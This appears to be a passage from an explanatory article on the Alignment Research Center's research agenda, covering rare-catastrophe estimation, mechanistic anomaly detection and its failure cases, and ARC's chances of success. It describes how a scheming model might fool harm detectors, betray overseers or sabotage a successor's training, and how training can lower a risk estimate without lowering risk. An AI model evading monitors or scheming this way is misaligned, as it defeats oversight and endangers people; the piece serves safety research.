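With k = 1,000, a probability of 10⁻⁹ can rise to 10⁻⁶. Over ten billion requests, the average number of catastrophes would then rise from 10 to 10,000. This worst case occurs when all the harmful inputs become 1,000 times likelier, which could happen if users shared a working jailbreak. To stay below 10⁻⁹ after such a change, a developer would need a probability below 10⁻¹² before it.

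The formula does not cover inputs that were impossible under D but can now occur, because they have become infinitely more likely. It also requires a value for k, which is hard to find because samples contain so little information about the rarest inputs.

### When the detector can be fooled

An estimate of E[C(M(x))] includes only catastrophes that the detector C flags. Suppose one input in 10¹² leads a model to do harm that C flags, and one in a million leads it to do harm that C misses. A perfect estimator would return 10⁻¹².

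Some harms would be hard for any detector to recognize. Winer's definition of catastrophe includes a model sabotaging the training of a newer model, which might later carry out a coup. He says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what it should align models to.

For detectors that a model might fool, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether an output looks good for the usual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means finding out what a model knows but doesn't report.) In a trusted set of examples, the diamond always stays in the vault, and the model predicts a steady picture because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a robber replaces the diamond with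 a fake between two frames, the model still predicts a steady picture, but the usual explanation no longer applies because the picture is steady only because the robber copied the diamond carefully.

To use this in training, the Alignment Research Center would first make C good enough that a model could fool it only by deliberately trying. It would then find an explanation of why C usually labels the model's outputs harmless. A second detector, A, would return 1 whenever C returned 0 for some other reason. Engineers would train the model to minimize

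E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}],

which is the probability that at least one of the detectors raises an alarm.

However, a reason can be unusual without being bad. Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks the vault with nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted examples. If the AI saves the diamond with its own nanobots, A might raise a false alarm. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher wrote that false alarms were among the objections they took most seriously.

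ARC's idea is to tell the two cases apart by removing half of a plan's actions and checking whether the cameras still agree. Half of a plan to fake the pictures might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault, while half of an honest plan might let the robber get the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi notes that this test fails when an honest AI is protecting the cameras from a robber who wants to tamper with them, because removing half its actions leaves some cameras unprotected and the pictures disagree. He says ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

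ARC hopes that a deceptive model's betrayal would count as an anomaly because its answers would have a different cause than in training. During training, the model consistently decides to answer honestly, so its answers vary with its beliefs about the world. During a betrayal, they depend on what would help its plan. But Matolcsi argues that the underlying reason could be the same in both cases, since a scheming model always does whatever will help it gain power later.

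In 2026, Winer wrote that nobody had managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it was mostly on hold at ARC. Other researchers have tested simpler versions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used language models designed to behave differently in certain contexts, and trained detectors to flag when a model was in a substantially different situation from the one in the training examples. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

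### Training against the estimate

Engineers could also train the model to lower the estimate, even if they don't trust its exact value, but this might not lower the risk.

Consider again the made-up network that does harm when an internal signal is above 8, and the estimator that uses only the signal's mean and variance. Suppose training makes the signal's ordinary variation 10% smaller, but the rare trigger still adds 10 to the signal:

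| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of harm | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| True probability of harm | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The estimate falls by a factor of about 2,000 because a signal that varies less around 10 is less likely to drop below 8, but the true probability rises slightly. This can happen without the model scheming, because training changes whichever weights lower the estimate, and this estimate barely depends on the trigger.

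If the explanation π described the trigger, the estimate would be close to the true value, and training could not lower the estimate much further without weakening the trigger or making it rarer. ARC plans to update π throughout training so that it describes the trigger, but nobody has shown that this works. The distillation experiment used no explanation and involved no rare harm.

Training against the estimate would also make it less useful in a safety case. A low estimate is good evidence of low risk if nobody has tried to lower it, but training could lower the estimate without lowering the risk. After such training, reviewers would need other evidence that the risk fell, such as a red-team search whose results the engineers didn't use in training.

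### How likely is ARC to succeed?

In August 2026, Christiano estimated that ARC had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about the models' behavior that it couldn't answer by sampling. It would have to do all this before broadly superhuman AI made its researchers' work obsolete.

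Christiano sees ARC's work as a backup plan. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks that if ARC succeeds, its work would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the high chance of failure, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce that risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks that if ARC fails, this could well become clear by about August 2027.

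According to the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC can't promise that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning any AI systems it builds. Even if ARC's method succeeds, a safety case based on its estimate would therefore cover only one model, and that model's successors would need their own.

Christiano runs ARC, so his figures are not independent, and nobody outside ARC seems to have published competing ones. The most detailed critiques come from people who have worked there. Despite his objections, Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance that the research would produce a useful technique along the way.

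*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* is by a researcher who left a work trial of about three months at ARC believing it was a mistake to look for a single theory covering both logical proof and statistical reasoning. After a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the researcher decided that ARC had identified an interesting class of questions and a theory that might be useful. The researcher still expects the most ambitious versions of the no-coincidence principle to fail. For example, a circuit could check cases of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and output 0 as long as the hypothesis holds. Fully explaining why it always outputs 0 could require proving the hypothesis. But mathematics is useful even though some true statements have no proof, and the researcher thinks heuristic arguments could be useful despite similar gaps.
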